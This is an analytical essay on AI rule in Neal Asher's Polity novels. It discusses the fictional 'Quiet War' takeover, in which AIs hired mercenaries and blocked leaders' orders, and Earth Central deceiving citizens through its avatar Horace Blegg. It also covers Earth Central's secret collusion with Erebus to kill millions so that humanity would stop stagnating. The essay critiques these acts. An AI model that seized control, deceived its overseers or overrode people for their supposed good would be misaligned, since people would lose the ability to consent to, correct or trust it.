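# Earth Central and AI government in Neal Asher's Polity novels

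## The Polity and how its AIs took power

The Polity is the interstellar state where most of the novels by British science fiction writer Neal Asher (born 1961) are set. Humans and artificial intelligences share it, and the AIs govern. An AI called Earth Central rules the Polity from Earth, while lesser AIs run individual worlds. People there live in comfort and can live for centuries. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *Brass Man*, humans have considerable freedom, but the AIs make all the important decisions.

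In *Building the Polity*, Asher (2017) traces the setting to the British small presses of the 1980s. In the first Polity story, an agent steals a sample of hull metal from an alien ship. That story gave rise to the huge crab-like aliens Asher later named the prador, and to Horace Blegg, a mysterious man who worked for the AIs running human civilisation. AI rule was therefore part of the setting before any novel explained it. Asher describes the early novels as "a process of explaining and gluing things together", and the history of the takeover seems to be part of that process.

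SF Encyclopedia's *Asher, Neal* gives the dates of the novels. Five books, from *Gridlinked* (2001) to *Line War* (2008), follow Ian Cormac, an agent of Earth Central Security (ECS, the Polity's military, police and intelligence service). A prequel, *Shadow of the Scorpion*, also appeared in 2008. The Spatterjay trilogy (2002 to 2009) centres on an ocean planet of that name, the Transformation trilogy (2015 to 2017) on a rogue AI, and the Rise of the Jain trilogy (2018 to 2020) on a dangerous ancient technology. The Time's Shadow trilogy began with *Dark Diamond* in 2025. Standalone novels include *Prador Moon* (2006), *The Technician* (2010) and *War Bodies* (2023).

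### From tools to rulers

Asher recounts the takeover chronologically in a summary he wrote for his publisher's website and reprinted on his blog, The Skinner. In the early years of space travel, national governments, the governments of single worlds or moons, and large corporations divide the solar system among them. Asher calls these bodies "polities" and says they "employ AI for gain". He does not state the consequence, but a polity that left its decisions to humans would presumably lose ground to rivals that let AIs decide, so each had a reason to give AIs a little more control.

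Then a scientist, Iverus Skaidon, links his mind directly to an AI, the Craystein Computer. He invents faster-than-light travel through underspace and dies almost at once. In *Brass Man* (2005), a fictional author named Gordon explains the death. People in the Polity normally connect to AIs through augs, which they wear, or gridlinks, which sit inside the skull, and both devices act as buffers. Without a buffer, the AI gains what Gordon calls "imagination, vision, psychosis" from the human, and the human gains the AI's processing power. For a moment the combined mind surpasses every other mind of its time, but then the human half burns out. The Craystein survived, though even other AIs now find its messages obscure. The invention that made an interstellar state possible therefore needed a human as well as an AI, even though characters in the novels call the AIs better at everything.

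Faster-than-light travel sets off a diaspora. Groups leave the solar system, usually frozen in their ships, and found colonies. Shortly afterwards, in Asher's words, "the AIs decide enough is enough and firmly take over." People later call this "relatively bloodless coup" the Quiet War. AIs guide a second wave of settlers outward, and it often runs into the first. Skaidon's work also leads to the runcible, a gate for instantaneous travel between worlds, named after a word in Edward Lear's nonsense poems. The version of Asher's summary now on the publisher's site, *An introduction to Neal Asher's Polity Universe books*, keeps the bloodless coup but drops "enough is enough", the summary's one hint of why the AIs acted.

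The first colonists had left the solar system before the AIs took power, so they had no part in whatever the people who stayed accepted. The Polity later reached the colonists' descendants as an outside power.

The chronology that Asher posted on his website in 2006, as the one he was "presently working with", gives no exact year for the Quiet War. It places the war between 2050 and 2250, along with the settling of the solar system and a series of corporate wars. It dates Skaidon's experiment to 2190 and the first working runcible to 2260. If the AIs took over shortly after Skaidon, as in Asher's summary, the Quiet War would fall between 2190 and 2250. But the summary and the chronology do not quite agree. In the chronology, some ships already have early underspace drives, a stolen ship reaches Spatterjay in 2130, and Skaidon's contribution is the runcible and a "more efficient" engine.

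These dates are only a rough guide. A later copy of the chronology, in ISFDB's *Series:Polity Universe*, has the same two-century window for the Quiet War but moves the start of a prador kingdom from 2330 to 2348. On the forum SFF Chronicles, Asher explained that he keeps the timeline for his own use and that every new story makes a mistake more likely. In the Barnes & Noble interview *All About A.I., Sprawling Future Histories, and Dino-Men*, he named continuity errors as the biggest challenge of writing stories that span a thousand years. The dates are still firm enough to show that Cormac, who was born in 2339, never knew a human government on Earth. The Cormac novels run from 2434 to 2444, at least 180 years after the takeover.

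### The explanation in *Brass Man*

In his summaries, Asher establishes that the AIs took over but says little about why they succeeded. He explains this in an epigraph, one of the short passages from imaginary books that open his chapters. *Quiet War* (2026), by the technology writer Gilad Yadin, quotes the epigraph's opening, in which the imaginary author finds even the word "war" overly dramatic and prefers "a slow usurpation of human political and military power."

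The middle of the passage, which appears in Goodreads' *Brass Man Quotes*, describes how the AIs took power. They set themselves up as corporations, grew very rich and hired armies of human mercenaries. When national leaders ordered a launch or an attack, the order either did not arrive or had no effect. Leaders who ordered the destruction of the AIs found that they had no weapons and no control over their surroundings. The forces against them were stronger, and public opinion was, "on the whole", against them too.

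The AIs were able to take power because people had long despised their human leaders and soon saw that the AIs "were better at running everything." It is also very hard to rouse people to revolution when they are comfortable and well off.

This is rougher than the name Quiet War suggests. "Relatively bloodless" allows for some bloodshed, and the use of hired armies makes it likely. The two accounts are also hard to reconcile on pace, because a slow usurpation would not usually be called a coup. Perhaps the AIs gathered power over decades and acted openly only once the leaders had little left to resist with. This would fit both accounts, though Asher does not offer the explanation in either.

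How the AIs won is a separate question from whether they had a right to rule. Three common tests of a government's legitimacy, or right to rule, are how well it governs, whether the people under it agreed to it, and whether anyone can hold it to account. The epigraph's fictional author claims that the AIs ran things better and that people did not revolt. These are claims about competence and acquiescence, and even together they do not show that people consented to AI rule.

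The reviewer at Kara.Reviews accepts the claim about competence, describing the AIs in *The Line of Polity*, the second Cormac novel, as benevolent dictators "not because they conquered us but because they're just better at it." The epigraph in the next novel makes that contrast hard to maintain, because its AIs govern better and also have the mercenaries. Even if the AIs do govern better, that gives people a good reason to choose them but doesn't show that anyone did. The AIs would still need people's consent, just as the best surgeon in the city has to ask a patient before operating.

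Acquiescence is weaker evidence of approval than it looks. If, as the epigraph says, comfort makes revolution hard to rouse, then a comfortable population will stay quiet whether it approves of its rulers or merely puts up with them. Refusing would also have achieved little, because the AIs could stop a head of state's orders from taking effect. Neither Asher's summaries nor the epigraph mentions a vote, a treaty or any moment at which people could have said no and been heeded. The imaginary author, who is plainly on the AIs' side, still calls the takeover a "usurpation", which means taking power without a right to it.

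*Gridlinked* has a similar passage, which Goodreads' *Gridlinked Quotes* reproduces. The speaker says "most right-thinking people" agree that humans are "not to be trusted with our own destiny" and are glad of things as they are. The phrase "right-thinking" implies that anyone who disagrees is not. Another *Brass Man* passage on the Goodreads page describes a rule that limited citizenship and its rights to beings above a certain level of intelligence. All AIs and some particularly bright pigs qualified, but some humans did not, and there were protests. The writer says "it was decided" but not who decided it.

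Public opinion is better evidence of consent than comfort and silence are. When human leaders tried to destroy the AIs, most people took the AIs' side. That is closer to a choice than putting up with a government is, because people preferred one of two parties. They despised the governments they abandoned, so the AIs may have taken little that ordinary people felt they had. This support should count for something, but people gave it in a crisis, with no terms and no date at which they could reconsider. The AIs also controlled the channels that failed to carry the leaders' orders. The epigraph doesn't suggest that the AIs shaped what the public heard, but they were evidently able to. Support given around 2200 could also hardly bind people born in 2339.

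In the first chapter of *Brass Man*, Cormac is aboard the *Jack Ketch*, a modern warship whose AI takes no orders from a human captain. Asher explains that the ship has no facility for "AI burn", a means of killing the AI, because its builders worked after the period of "extreme paranoia about AIs taking over ... when they had." This emergency switch was a crude way to hold a ruler to account, and the designers of at least this ship left it out.

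### How far to trust the epigraphs

That remark about the *Jack Ketch* comes from the novel's narration, in a passage close to Cormac's own thoughts. The explanation of the Quiet War comes from an epigraph, which affects how far readers can rely on it. Many of Asher's epigraphs are drawn from two imaginary reference works, Gordon's *How It Is*, the source of the account of Skaidon's death, and the *Quince Guide*, "compiled by humans". Letson (2023), in *Russell Letson Reviews War Bodies by Neal Asher*, calls the epigraphs "sometimes acerbic" and credits them with much of the political flavour that distinguishes the Polity from the Culture, Iain M. Banks's better-known AI-run civilisation. The label on the *Quince Guide* is a pointed joke, since it would be unnecessary in a society where readers assumed that humans wrote their reference books.

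These fictional writers are openly opinionated. Gordon calls the AIs "our silicon saints", which is hard to read as simple praise. He also dismisses as "fog" the speculation that filters or biological support might let a human survive a direct link, because somebody would already be doing it. His confidence looks premature at best, since Asher's later novels give a leading part to Orlandine, whom the publisher's introduction describes as half AI and half human. Another *Brass Man* passage is a tirade against the "soft and deluded" liberals of the twenty-first century. It ends by comparing AIs to the grown-up abused children of humanity, a much less flattering account of the takeover than one about good administration.

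In *Neal Asher - Line War* (2013), a review of the last Cormac novel, Markus notes that some of the chapter introductions are misleading, and complains that Asher likes to report a conversation word for word up to the key fact and then withhold it. These introductions are therefore best read as testimony from people inside the Polity. They are good evidence of what people there write and believe about their rulers, but weaker evidence of what happened unless the narration or Asher's own summaries confirm it.

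By that standard, the claim that the AIs took over is secure, since Asher confirms it in both places. The claim that the takeover was largely bloodless is also secure, at least as Asher's own view. The details about the mercenaries, the blocked orders and the friendly public rest on the epigraph, as does the claim that people quickly saw the AIs were better at running everything. That last claim is also the most convenient for the AIs, and the person making it presumably lives under them. Readers of the series tend to accept it with reservations. *The Technician* (2025), a post on the SelfAwarePatterns blog, describes AIs who rule "more or less benignly" and then warns that the qualifier "more or less" matters a lot.

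### Yadin's comparison with the present

Yadin, whose site Y/NOTES covers technology law, ethics and culture, published his essay on 8 February 2026. He finds the Quiet War a far more realistic AI takeover than the sudden nuclear attack of the *Terminator* films, and he thinks that "our quiet war has already begun." He means that institutions in finance, hiring, media, logistics and government are gradually delegating more decisions to automated systems, while individuals hand over their own thinking because it is convenient. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Yadin reports researchers' doubts that the overseers can judge what they approve rather than simply rubber-stamp it.

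The comparison works best for the first stage of Asher's history, when the rival polities still thought of AI as something they used. It works less well for the seizure of power. Yadin calls the Quiet War "mostly voluntary", but his quotation from the epigraph omits the passage about mercenary armies and disarmed leaders, which comes between the slow usurpation and the contented public.

He concedes that the Polity's AIs differ greatly from the AI systems of early 2026. The Polity's AIs have personalities, views and agendas of their own, while he saw the 2026 systems as having no goals and carrying out processes that people and institutions had defined. He fears power without a ruler, "an algorithmic dictatorship with no dictator to blame or overthrow." The Polity does have a ruler to blame, because Earth Central has a name, gives orders and employs agents to carry them out.

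## How the Polity is governed: AI rulers, agents and human choice

Earth Central governs mostly through other AIs. The first chapter of *Gridlinked*, available on the book's Worlds Without End page, shows several of them at work on the planet Cheyne III, where Cormac is living undercover among terrorists. His hotel's AI takes messages and announces visitors, but Cormac does not rely on it because low-level AIs are too easily fooled. A city AI takes control of flying cars at the city limits and lands them. The AI that runs the planet's runcible is far more powerful than either. It can fire a laser from orbit, and it gives Cormac orders while taking its own orders from Earth Central.

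Ships have AIs too. In *Line War* (Asher, 2008), a cargo hauler's AI flees an alien vessel by accelerating so hard that it expects to kill some of the crew. It reasons that staying could kill them all, and nobody on board has a say. The dreadnought in *The Line of Polity*, by contrast, has an AI, Occam, and a human, Tomalon, whom Kara.Reviews describes as a pair.

Besides human agents such as Cormac, ECS has elite soldiers called Sparkind, some of them human and some Golem, androids that can pass for people. It also has war drones, fighting machines with minds of their own. One of them, Arach, is a chrome spider about five feet across who switches himself off when he is bored and wakes at the prospect of violence. Gant, a human soldier killed on one of Cormac's missions, returns to service as a recorded mind in a Golem body. The highest-ranking human in ECS is Horace Blegg.

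Asher is vague about how the senior AIs rank against one another. In *Line War*, an AI named Jerusalem runs a giant ship, has turned a whole planetary system into a fortress and sends agents on missions, but the first chapter does not explain who gave it this authority. The narration mentions the Polity's "ruling AIs" in the plural, which suggests that Earth Central does not govern alone. Earth Central also seems to involve itself in small matters. On the remote planet Cull, a former ship's AI believes that Earth Central is keeping survey teams out of a single village.

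When Earth Central tells the AI governing the planet Klurhammon to escape an attack, that AI chooses to stay. Earth Central may only have been giving advice. If it was giving an order, a planetary AI can disobey one, and the Polity's rulers are individuals with consciences rather than parts of one machine. That is reassuring in some ways, but it would also make it harder for a citizen to know which AI to blame.

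### The runcible and the governor of Klurhammon

Runcibles work through underspace, which has neither time nor distance, according to an epigraph from Gordon's *How It Is*. From underspace, all runcibles are in the same place at the same time. The traveller enters with information about who he is and where and when he should come out, and the runcible AIs use it to retrieve him. Gordon tells his readers that they cannot understand this because they evolved to think linearly. If he is right, humans could not run a runcible themselves, and a world that gets one must also accept its AI.

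That AI then controls the fastest way on and off the planet, and the planet's trade soon comes to depend on it. On Cheyne III and Klurhammon, the AI also commands weapons in orbit. On Samarkand, a frozen world in *Gridlinked*, the Polity used energy from the runcible to warm the planet, so when the runcible exploded, the places that survived the blast became too cold to live in. A local human government might continue alongside such a powerful AI, but it could do little that the AI opposed.

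Asher gives an example at the start of *Line War*. Klurhammon has two million people, one city and a profitable business growing biological components on high-tech farms. It belongs to the Polity but has no runcible, and cargo ships collect its harvests. The inhabitants claim their population is too small to warrant a runcible, but in reality they enjoy their small society and don't want to make it easier for outsiders to visit.

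Twenty years before the novel begins, the runcible arrives with an AI that becomes "effectively the planetary governor". Asher writes of the locals, "It was not their decision to make." They object at first, but the objections die away when the crowds of visitors they feared fail to appear and some of their products earn more because they now travel by runcible. The few visitors who do come find the locals respectful but not very warm, and soon even fewer come.

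The AIs have a reasonable defence, since the inhabitants' official argument was a pretext, their fears turned out to be wrong, and they became richer without having to change how they lived. But the runcible brought a new governor along with the transport link, and the profits from the link seem to have quieted complaints about both. Those profits are good evidence that Klurhammon benefited from faster trade, but, as with the Quiet War, good results don't show that anyone agreed to the new ruler.

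The governor proves to be devoted to them. When Earth Central tells it to flee, it quotes the official view that its world is "of no tactical importance" and says it will stay and do what it can for the inhabitants. It dies seconds later. Klurhammon's people were fortunate in their ruler, but they had no part in choosing it and would have had no obvious way to remove a worse one.

### What an agent may decide

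Cormac works directly for the AIs, and in the same chapter of *Line War* he has less freedom than his reputation suggests. With nothing to do aboard Jerusalem's ship, he offers to inspect some suspicious objects in an asteroid field, but Jerusalem tells him that this will not be necessary. When the news from Klurhammon arrives, he heads for the door at once, then stops because he dislikes "his own unthinking reaction" and goes back to ask his lover Mika, a scientist, to come with him.

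"I cannot allow that," Jerusalem says, with good reason. Two spheres of a vast alien entity named Dragon are nearby, and Dragon communicates better with Mika than with anyone else there. Jerusalem adds that her presence would constrain Cormac. He had already thought the same, and is ashamed of his relief.

Next Cormac asks to select his own team, and learns that Jerusalem has already notified the people who are available. He is annoyed that it has probably worked out whom he wanted. Jerusalem has also influenced who is available, since several of the people he asks about now have other postings, though one of them, a Sparkind soldier named Hailex, chose his by applying to train as an agent. Finally Cormac asks for his usual ship. It has no engines yet, so Jerusalem gives him the *King of Hearts*, whose AI once went rogue and later rescued him. He doesn't trust that AI, and guesses that Jerusalem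 wants it to prove itself on this mission, but he accepts the ship.

Cormac would have made the same decision about Mika as Jerusalem does, but he plainly would have preferred a different ship. Jerusalem decides in both cases and Cormac goes along with it. An agent whose employer usually predicts his choices correctly might not notice when it starts to overrule him. However, Cormac has told nobody that he has recently become able to sense ships moving through underspace, and he hides from Mika his suspicion that the AIs are doing too little about the enemy.

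The runcible AI in *Gridlinked* treats Cormac more harshly. As terrorists in a flying car chase him, he asks it for a laser strike. It refuses to fire over the city, then tells him he will have to wait several more minutes. When he loses his temper, it remarks that he has kept "at least some emotional response" and destroys the car. It then explains that Earth Central told it to test him. The test has a humane enough purpose, since years of direct connection to the AI network have been draining away Cormac's feelings, but the AI let him believe he was about to die to find out how he would react.

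### What citizens keep

Even on Cheyne III, whose main city is not rich by Earth's standards, people have gardens, orchards and warm lakes between beautiful towers that AIs designed. People can choose how old they look. Hailex is in his sixties but appears to be in his twenties. They can also remake their bodies. In one afternoon on Cheyne III, Cormac passes a woman with cat's eyes, and the terrorists run into a man with scales and fangs.

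Citizens may also enhance their minds, or decline to, as Mika does. Cormac finds that until about four years before *Line War*, an average of 46 per cent of citizens had chosen augmentation. After a series of disasters, the figure in his quadrant of the Polity has reached 62 per cent. He thinks people are frightened enough to want more individual power, though he suspects he may be reading too much into the figures. If he is right, augmentation is partly a substitute for politics, since citizens can't vote on how the AIs should handle the danger.

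None of these freedoms gives them any control over who governs. In a Goodreads review of *The Line of Polity*, Stephen says that most people are content, as one would expect from the *Brass Man* epigraph, but that the Separatist movement is large and growing.

### The Separatists

Separatists want their worlds to leave the Polity. Angelina Pelter, one of their leaders on Cheyne III, thinks of Earth Central as a "silicon autocrat" from which she must defend her home. The local grievance concerns dark otters, large native animals that swarm in the planet's seas. Many colonists want the space for industrial sea farming, and some have suggested thinning out the otters with a customised virus. The Polity forbids this under conservation rules dating from the planet's first colonisation. If anyone releases a virus, the Polity will fine the entire population and use the money to restore the otters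 from stored genes.

The colonists can fairly complain that the fine would punish everyone for what a few people did. They can also object that people who lived centuries ago accepted the conservation rules, and that nobody alive seems able to renegotiate them. But the rules did rest on an agreement, whereas Klurhammon got its runcible without one. The otters were also there first, and somebody has to protect them from people who would profit by killing them. The colonists who stood to gain most lived in mansions and villas, and the people of the city became resentful only when these wealthier neighbours told them what they were missing.

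This account comes largely through Cormac, who despises the whole affair and "could not forgive avoidable ignorance". He is hardly an impartial judge of whether a planet should govern itself. Angelina's own thoughts in the chapter's opening lines are about her home and her distrust of Earth Central, and she doesn't mention sea farming.

Her movement is also murderous. She and her brother Arian have had a part in attacks that killed or maimed hundreds of people. After the fight with Cormac, Arian shoots a bystander who is already backing away with his hands up, then torments and kills him. A world with Arian in charge seems unlikely to be freer.

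The government's own methods are also harsh. Cormac kills Angelina in self-defence as she is about to shoot him, but the AI had already given him permission to use "maximum sanction", which he recognises as a favourite AI euphemism for murder. She gets no trial, and he feeds her body to one of the otters so that she will disappear, which rules out an inquest. Letson finds a "quite troubling degree of ruthlessness" in the way the AIs deal with the Polity's dangers, and here they apply it to one of their own citizens.

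Whether the Separatists had a peaceful alternative matters a great deal to their case. A passage of *The Line of Polity*, which Dirk Grobbelaar quotes in his Goodreads review, describes the border shifting as worlds "were subsumed by or seceded from" the Polity, so some worlds evidently do leave. If Cheyne III could have left by asking, its terrorists have very little excuse. But the passage concerns the frontier, where the Polity's control is presumably weakest, and it does not explain how a world secedes or whether the AIs must agree.

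### Worlds outside

Beyond that border, called the Line, AI government and Polity law no longer apply. Fighting there is common. In an epigraph to *Line War*, Gordon says ECS usually finishes these "Line wars" quickly, but cleaning up takes longer. The only larger conflict he can name is the war with the prador, but he has heard rumours of others whose details are "never very clear", so even a well-informed citizen seems not to know everything the Polity does at its edges.

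The Polity's approach to outside worlds varies. On Spatterjay, in *The Skinner* (2002), it acts like a guardian. An AI called the Warden runs the runcible on the planet's moon and watches the planet from there, while the sea captains below largely manage their own affairs. The Warden can intervene, but it does not govern daily life as the AI on Klurhammon did.

In *Hilldiggers* (2007), the Polity makes contact with Sudoria and Brumal, two isolated human worlds that have fought each other for almost a century. It openly sends a diplomat, David McCrooger, who comes from Spatterjay, while a drone named Tigger watches the system in secret. The Polity has sensible reasons to spy on people who own weapons that can raise mountain ranges. But it knows far more about the Sudorians than they realise, so any agreement they reach with it will be less informed than they think.

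Masada, in *The Line of Polity* (2003), is the best test of whether the Polity waits for consent. A religious dictatorship, the Theocracy, rules the planet from space stations and keeps most of the population as slaves on the surface, where they cannot breathe the air unaided and orbital lasers can strike them at any time. A resistance movement hides in tunnels. According to SelfAwarePatterns, many people have heard that life is much better in the Polity and would love it to take over, but it will do so only if at least 80 per cent of the population votes for it. Stephen gives the same figure. A *Guardian* review quoted on Pan Macmillan's page for the novel describes the rebels as "trying to qualify for humanitarian aid".

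Eighty per cent is a high threshold, and it gives the people of Masada a choice that the people of Klurhammon never had, apparently because Masada was outside the Polity and Klurhammon was already in it. If so, a population chooses only once, when it joins, and its descendants are bound by that choice.

The vote on Masada is also complicated, because the alternative to the Polity is slavery and almost any offer would win. Phil, another Goodreads reviewer, notes that the Polity secretly supports the resistance, and that the AIs care about Masada because its rulers supply Separatist groups. The AIs therefore help to organise the request they are waiting for, and have their own reasons for wanting it. A synopsis on Worlds Without End calls Masada "a world about to be subsumed", as if the outcome were already settled. The slaves' wish for rescue is still real, and the 80 per cent threshold may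 be too high, since it leaves people in slavery while the rebels collect votes.

The recorded votes eventually reach the threshold, as SelfAwarePatterns recounts. By then, an outbreak of Jain technology, which is ancient, alien and takes control of its users, has given the Polity another reason to come. The Theocracy falls before the Polity arrives. The new government imposes a general amnesty, but twenty years later some of the old revolutionaries still reject it and are hunting down, torturing and killing the Theocracy's former officials.

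## Earth Central's crime and its punishment in Polity Agent and Line War, 2006 to 2008

Jain technology was a danger that the Polity came to deal with on Masada. In *Polity Agent* (2006), the fourth Cormac novel, someone is deliberately handing it out in packages called nodes. According to Hobbit (2006), in *Polity Agent by Neal Asher*, the technology invades an intelligent species and then uses its victims to take over new territory. Refugees who arrive through a runcible from eight hundred years in the future tell Cormac that it has destroyed the Makers, the aliens who built Dragon. By *Line War* (2008), four civilisations have fallen to it, according to Jon Courtenay Grimwood's SFX magazine review, *BOOK REVIEW Line War*, on GamesRadar+.

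### Erebus and Coloron

The enemy behind the gifts is Erebus, once the AI of the Polity dreadnought *Trafalgar*. It deserted after the war with the prador and took other AIs with it, some against their will. It has since merged with them and with Jain technology, and commands tens of thousands of ships.

A robot called the Legate delivers the nodes. One goes to Orlandine, a haiman (a human partly combined with AI) who is supervising the construction of a Dyson sphere, a shell built around a star to capture its energy. She commits murder to keep the node and, because she suspects a trap, runs away to study it in hiding. Another goes to a gang boss with Separatist ties on the planet Coloron, along with a promise of wealth and power. When he touches the node, it takes him over and begins to spread. The Polity stops it by obliterating an arcology, a single structure that houses a city's population.

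Taken by itself, the decision is terrible but defensible, because it sacrifices some to save others. The technology can seize both people and machines, and it would have taken more of them with every hour of delay. But this defence depends on whoever made the decision having had no part in causing the outbreak.

Events on Coloron also frightened people into augmenting themselves. The rise in augmentation from 46 to 62 per cent began after the disaster on Samarkand and became steep after Coloron. The true rise may be smaller, because the first figure covers the whole Polity and the second only Cormac's quadrant, which may have started above the average. Cormac, who has a gridlink himself, distrusts this "ready abandonment of humanity".

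### Horace Blegg

At the start of *Polity Agent*, Cormac is recovering from torture by Skellor, a human criminal armed with Jain technology. Cormac escaped by stepping through underspace, which no human should be able to do. The AI Jerusalem has removed his memories of the ordeal and will return them when it judges him ready. Removing them may be good medicine, but it also means that an AI decides what its own agent knows about himself. Scott, a reader on the novel's Goodreads page, notes that Cormac starts to wonder whether he can trust the AIs and keeps his new power secret.

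The only other person known to have that power is his mentor, Horace Blegg. People know Blegg as "the immortal survivor of Hiroshima", in the words of The Bookbag's *Polity Agent by Neal Asher*. Flashbacks through the novel follow his long life up to the founding of the Polity and beyond, and they lead him to doubt that history. KiwiReviews' *Polity Agent review* raises the question of whether he really exists. According to the fan-written page TV Tropes' *The Polity*, Blegg realises that he is Earth Central's avatar, a body through which it acts in the world. His whole existence has served to give Earth Central a view from the ground and humanity a mythical guardian.

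If that is right, Earth Central made Blegg. No AI existed in 1945, so his memory of Hiroshima must be false, and Earth Central must have supplied it. Blegg was the first person it deceived. The deception may have made him more useful, since a man who believes he is human will behave like one and report what a human would notice.

Earth Central's deception of everyone else was political. Blegg appeared to be the highest-ranking human in ECS, which made him the best evidence that a person could be close to the AIs and influence them. In fact he was an extension of Earth Central, the AIs' chief, so citizens who took comfort from his legend were trusting Earth Central while believing that they trusted a man. Cormac's position was stranger still, because Blegg was his mentor and Earth Central was his employer.

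Asher may not have planned this revelation when he invented Blegg. Miki, another Goodreads reader, suspects that some of the later revelations revise the earlier books. But Michael Mayer, reviewing *Line War* on Goodreads, found so much foreshadowing across the five novels that he wanted to reread them. The revelation fits what was already odd about Blegg, especially his inhuman power, and within the story the deception is centuries old.

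### The attack on Klurhammon

By the start of *Line War*, Blegg is dead and Erebus has ambushed a Polity fleet and destroyed much of it. Erebus's next target is Klurhammon, the farming world whose residents never asked for its runcible.

The cargo hauler *Lubeck* is the first ship to meet the attacker. Its AI accelerates to escape, knowing that some of the crew will die. The AI is right that staying would be fatal, but it acts too late, and a missile vaporises the ship before the injured can die of their injuries. The decision was still reasonable given what the AI knew, because the whole crew was in danger and each of them had a better chance of living if the ship ran.

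The planetary AI has a few seconds longer. Earth Central has ordered it to escape, and it could, because it is a lozenge of crystal and a rail gun is ready to fire it into space. Instead it fires its orbital weapons, which do almost no damage. The enemy's beam then destroys the AI, the runcible and the centre of the city, killing fifty thousand people.

The AI's last act is to broadcast what it knows about Erebus and Jain technology, with the advice to run away and hide. On a rock face outside the city, a young haiman named Cherub Egengy receives the message through the computer hardware in his body. The warning prompts him to cut his outside connections, and he finds a hostile program already inside, just in time to stop it from enslaving him. He then watches ten rod-shaped machines spread tentacles through the ruins, take control of burned survivors and send them out to kill the others.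 He concludes that the attackers are gathering information, though he can't see what they could want from such an unimportant world.

Klurhammon had only two million inhabitants and some of them survived, so the figure of "millions" killed in the publisher's synopsis of Asher's novel is too high. Jerusalem later reports the loss of a large proportion of the population.

The three AIs in this episode reason quite differently. The *Lubeck*'s AI risks some of its people to save the rest. Klurhammon's AI gives up its own life for people it probably can't save, while Earth Central orders an attempt to save that AI. The order has an innocent explanation, since the AI was perhaps the only thing on the planet that anyone could get out in the seconds available, but readers who know how the novel ends will find that explanation harder to accept.

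### Cormac's suspicion

When the news arrives, Cormac is in the planetary system that Jerusalem has fortified. Engineers there had been using huge mirrors and orbital stations to warm a cold planet with beamed solar energy. The survivors of the ambushed fleet have prepared the beams as weapons and are waiting for Erebus, who does not come.

Cormac cannot explain why Erebus staged an ambush that revealed its strength and achieved little beyond enraging the Polity. He is more troubled that the Polity's AIs, which think far faster than he does, are only responding to Erebus when they should be hunting it. He asks Jerusalem for its assessment and hears that the AIs "are puzzled" for the same reasons he is. Markus reports that other observers in the novel also find the Polity's preparations too little and too late.

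At this point, caution and guilt would explain the delay equally well. The AIs had just lost a fleet, and they had good reason to stay behind their defences against an enemy whose actions made no sense. Jerusalem may also be telling the truth, since a plot by Earth Central would not have had to include every senior AI.

According to TV Tropes, Erebus regards organic life as too weak to use Jain technology safely, yet it needed humans to connect with the technology at all. One of those humans survives in Erebus's merged mind and sabotages it. This is evidently Fiddler Randal, whom Mark Chitty calls a ghost in Erebus's machine in SFFWorld's *Line War by Neal Asher*. Randal recruits Orlandine for a plot against Erebus, and then Mr Crane, a brass Golem with a murderous past. Crane has reason to join because, in the first chapter, a gas attack on the planet Cull kills the part-human creatures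 in his care, and he buries them by hand.

### What Earth Central did

In March 2007, when he had written more than 100,000 words of *Line War*, Asher told Fantasy Book Critic (2007) that he meant to end the sequence with a twist. He disliked series in which a *deus ex machina* sorts everything out.

In a LibraryThing review of Asher's *Line War*, Bookstooge explains that Cormac, while chasing Erebus around the Polity, finds clues that can only mean that the AI ruling the Polity colluded with Erebus when Erebus first found Jain nodes. The AI did this because it judged that humanity was stagnating. Millions of people, possibly billions, have died. Cormac kills the AI, and one of its subminds, a lesser mind split off from it, takes over. The new ruler knows that Cormac may return if it goes as far out of bounds as its predecessor did.

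Bookstooge calls the dead AI "ECS", which is the name of the security service, but other readers' reviews show that he means Earth Central. A second reviewer on LibraryThing calls it EC, enjoys the idea of Cormac as "the bogeyman now" and thinks somebody has to keep Earth Central honest. On Goodreads, Noémie Crowley says the last chapters reveal Earth Central's power and everyone's scheming, and Michael Gray mentions the "darkly hilarious end" of an otherwise invincible authority figure. The killing and the succession are therefore well supported. The motive depends more heavily on Bookstooge's account, though it fits a question Grimwood finds in the novel, whether a civilisation that resists becoming something else destroys itself anyway.

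### The stagnation argument

Grimwood's question suggests how Earth Central might defend itself. Comfortable people whose rulers take all the important decisions have little reason to change. But the galaxy contains things that kill civilisations, and a civilisation that has stopped adapting will eventually meet one it can't survive. A serious threat now would force people to adapt while they still had time. The deaths would be dreadful, but far fewer than if nothing changed.

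The first step is plausible. Psychophant, a reader on Goodreads, observes that humanity is mostly irrelevant to the big events of the series, which only altered humans, AIs and aliens can influence. But Earth Central runs the system that made humans irrelevant. If people had stagnated because AIs decided everything for them, it could have started by letting them decide more. That would have made government somewhat less efficient and perhaps sometimes bad, but it would not have required burning a city. To justify mass killing, Earth Central would have to show that gentler remedies had failed, and it seems never to have tried this one.

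Some evidence suggests that the threat did change people. Augmentation increased, and Orlandine learned to control Jain technology, which had ruined nearly everyone else who touched it. Cormac stepped through underspace while Skellor was torturing him with that technology, so the man who kills Earth Central may be the best example of what it hoped to produce. But two extraordinary people are little to show for so many deaths, and one of them became a murderer on the way. Augmentation increased mainly because frightened people bought protection. It is doubtful that this makes a civilisation less stagnant, especially when the protection is a closer connection to machines.

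Earth Central also had no good reason to expect success. The Jain technology it allowed to spread had already destroyed every civilisation known to have taken it up. The Atheter, an ancient people, escaped complete extinction only by destroying their own intelligence, and their descendants live on Masada as animals called gabbleducks. TV Tropes notes that Jain technology responds to arrogance in advanced beings. Earth Central was confident that it could use this weapon to improve humanity, which made it a nearly ideal target for the weapon's makers.

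Earth Central also could not control its partner, Erebus, a deserter that had absorbed other AIs by force. In Bookstooge's account, Erebus's feints eventually clear a path to Earth. If Earth Central planned to stop the experiment before it became fatal, it very nearly failed.

Even a well-founded forecast would leave the question of who was harmed. Tim Hicks, on Goodreads, connects the novel with the principle of the greatest good for the greatest number, and asks how it works when it means sacrificing a couple of solar systems. The *Lubeck*'s AI could say that it had acted for the people it endangered, but Earth Central can't say that to the dead of Klurhammon, who did not live to benefit from a tougher humanity.

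Earth Central could not ask its citizens for consent without ruining the plan. They would adapt to the threat only if they believed it was real, so Earth Central had to keep the plan secret from them. Governments that conscript an army also send people to die without each person's agreement, but conscripts know there is a war and who declared it, and the survivors can hold the government responsible. Earth Central was secretly on both sides. Klurhammon's AI apparently knew no more than its citizens did, and it died defending them against Earth Central's accomplice.

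The crime also weakens the best argument for AI rule, that AIs govern better than humans. No human politician could have made a mistake as large as Earth Central's, because no human had that much power or trust.

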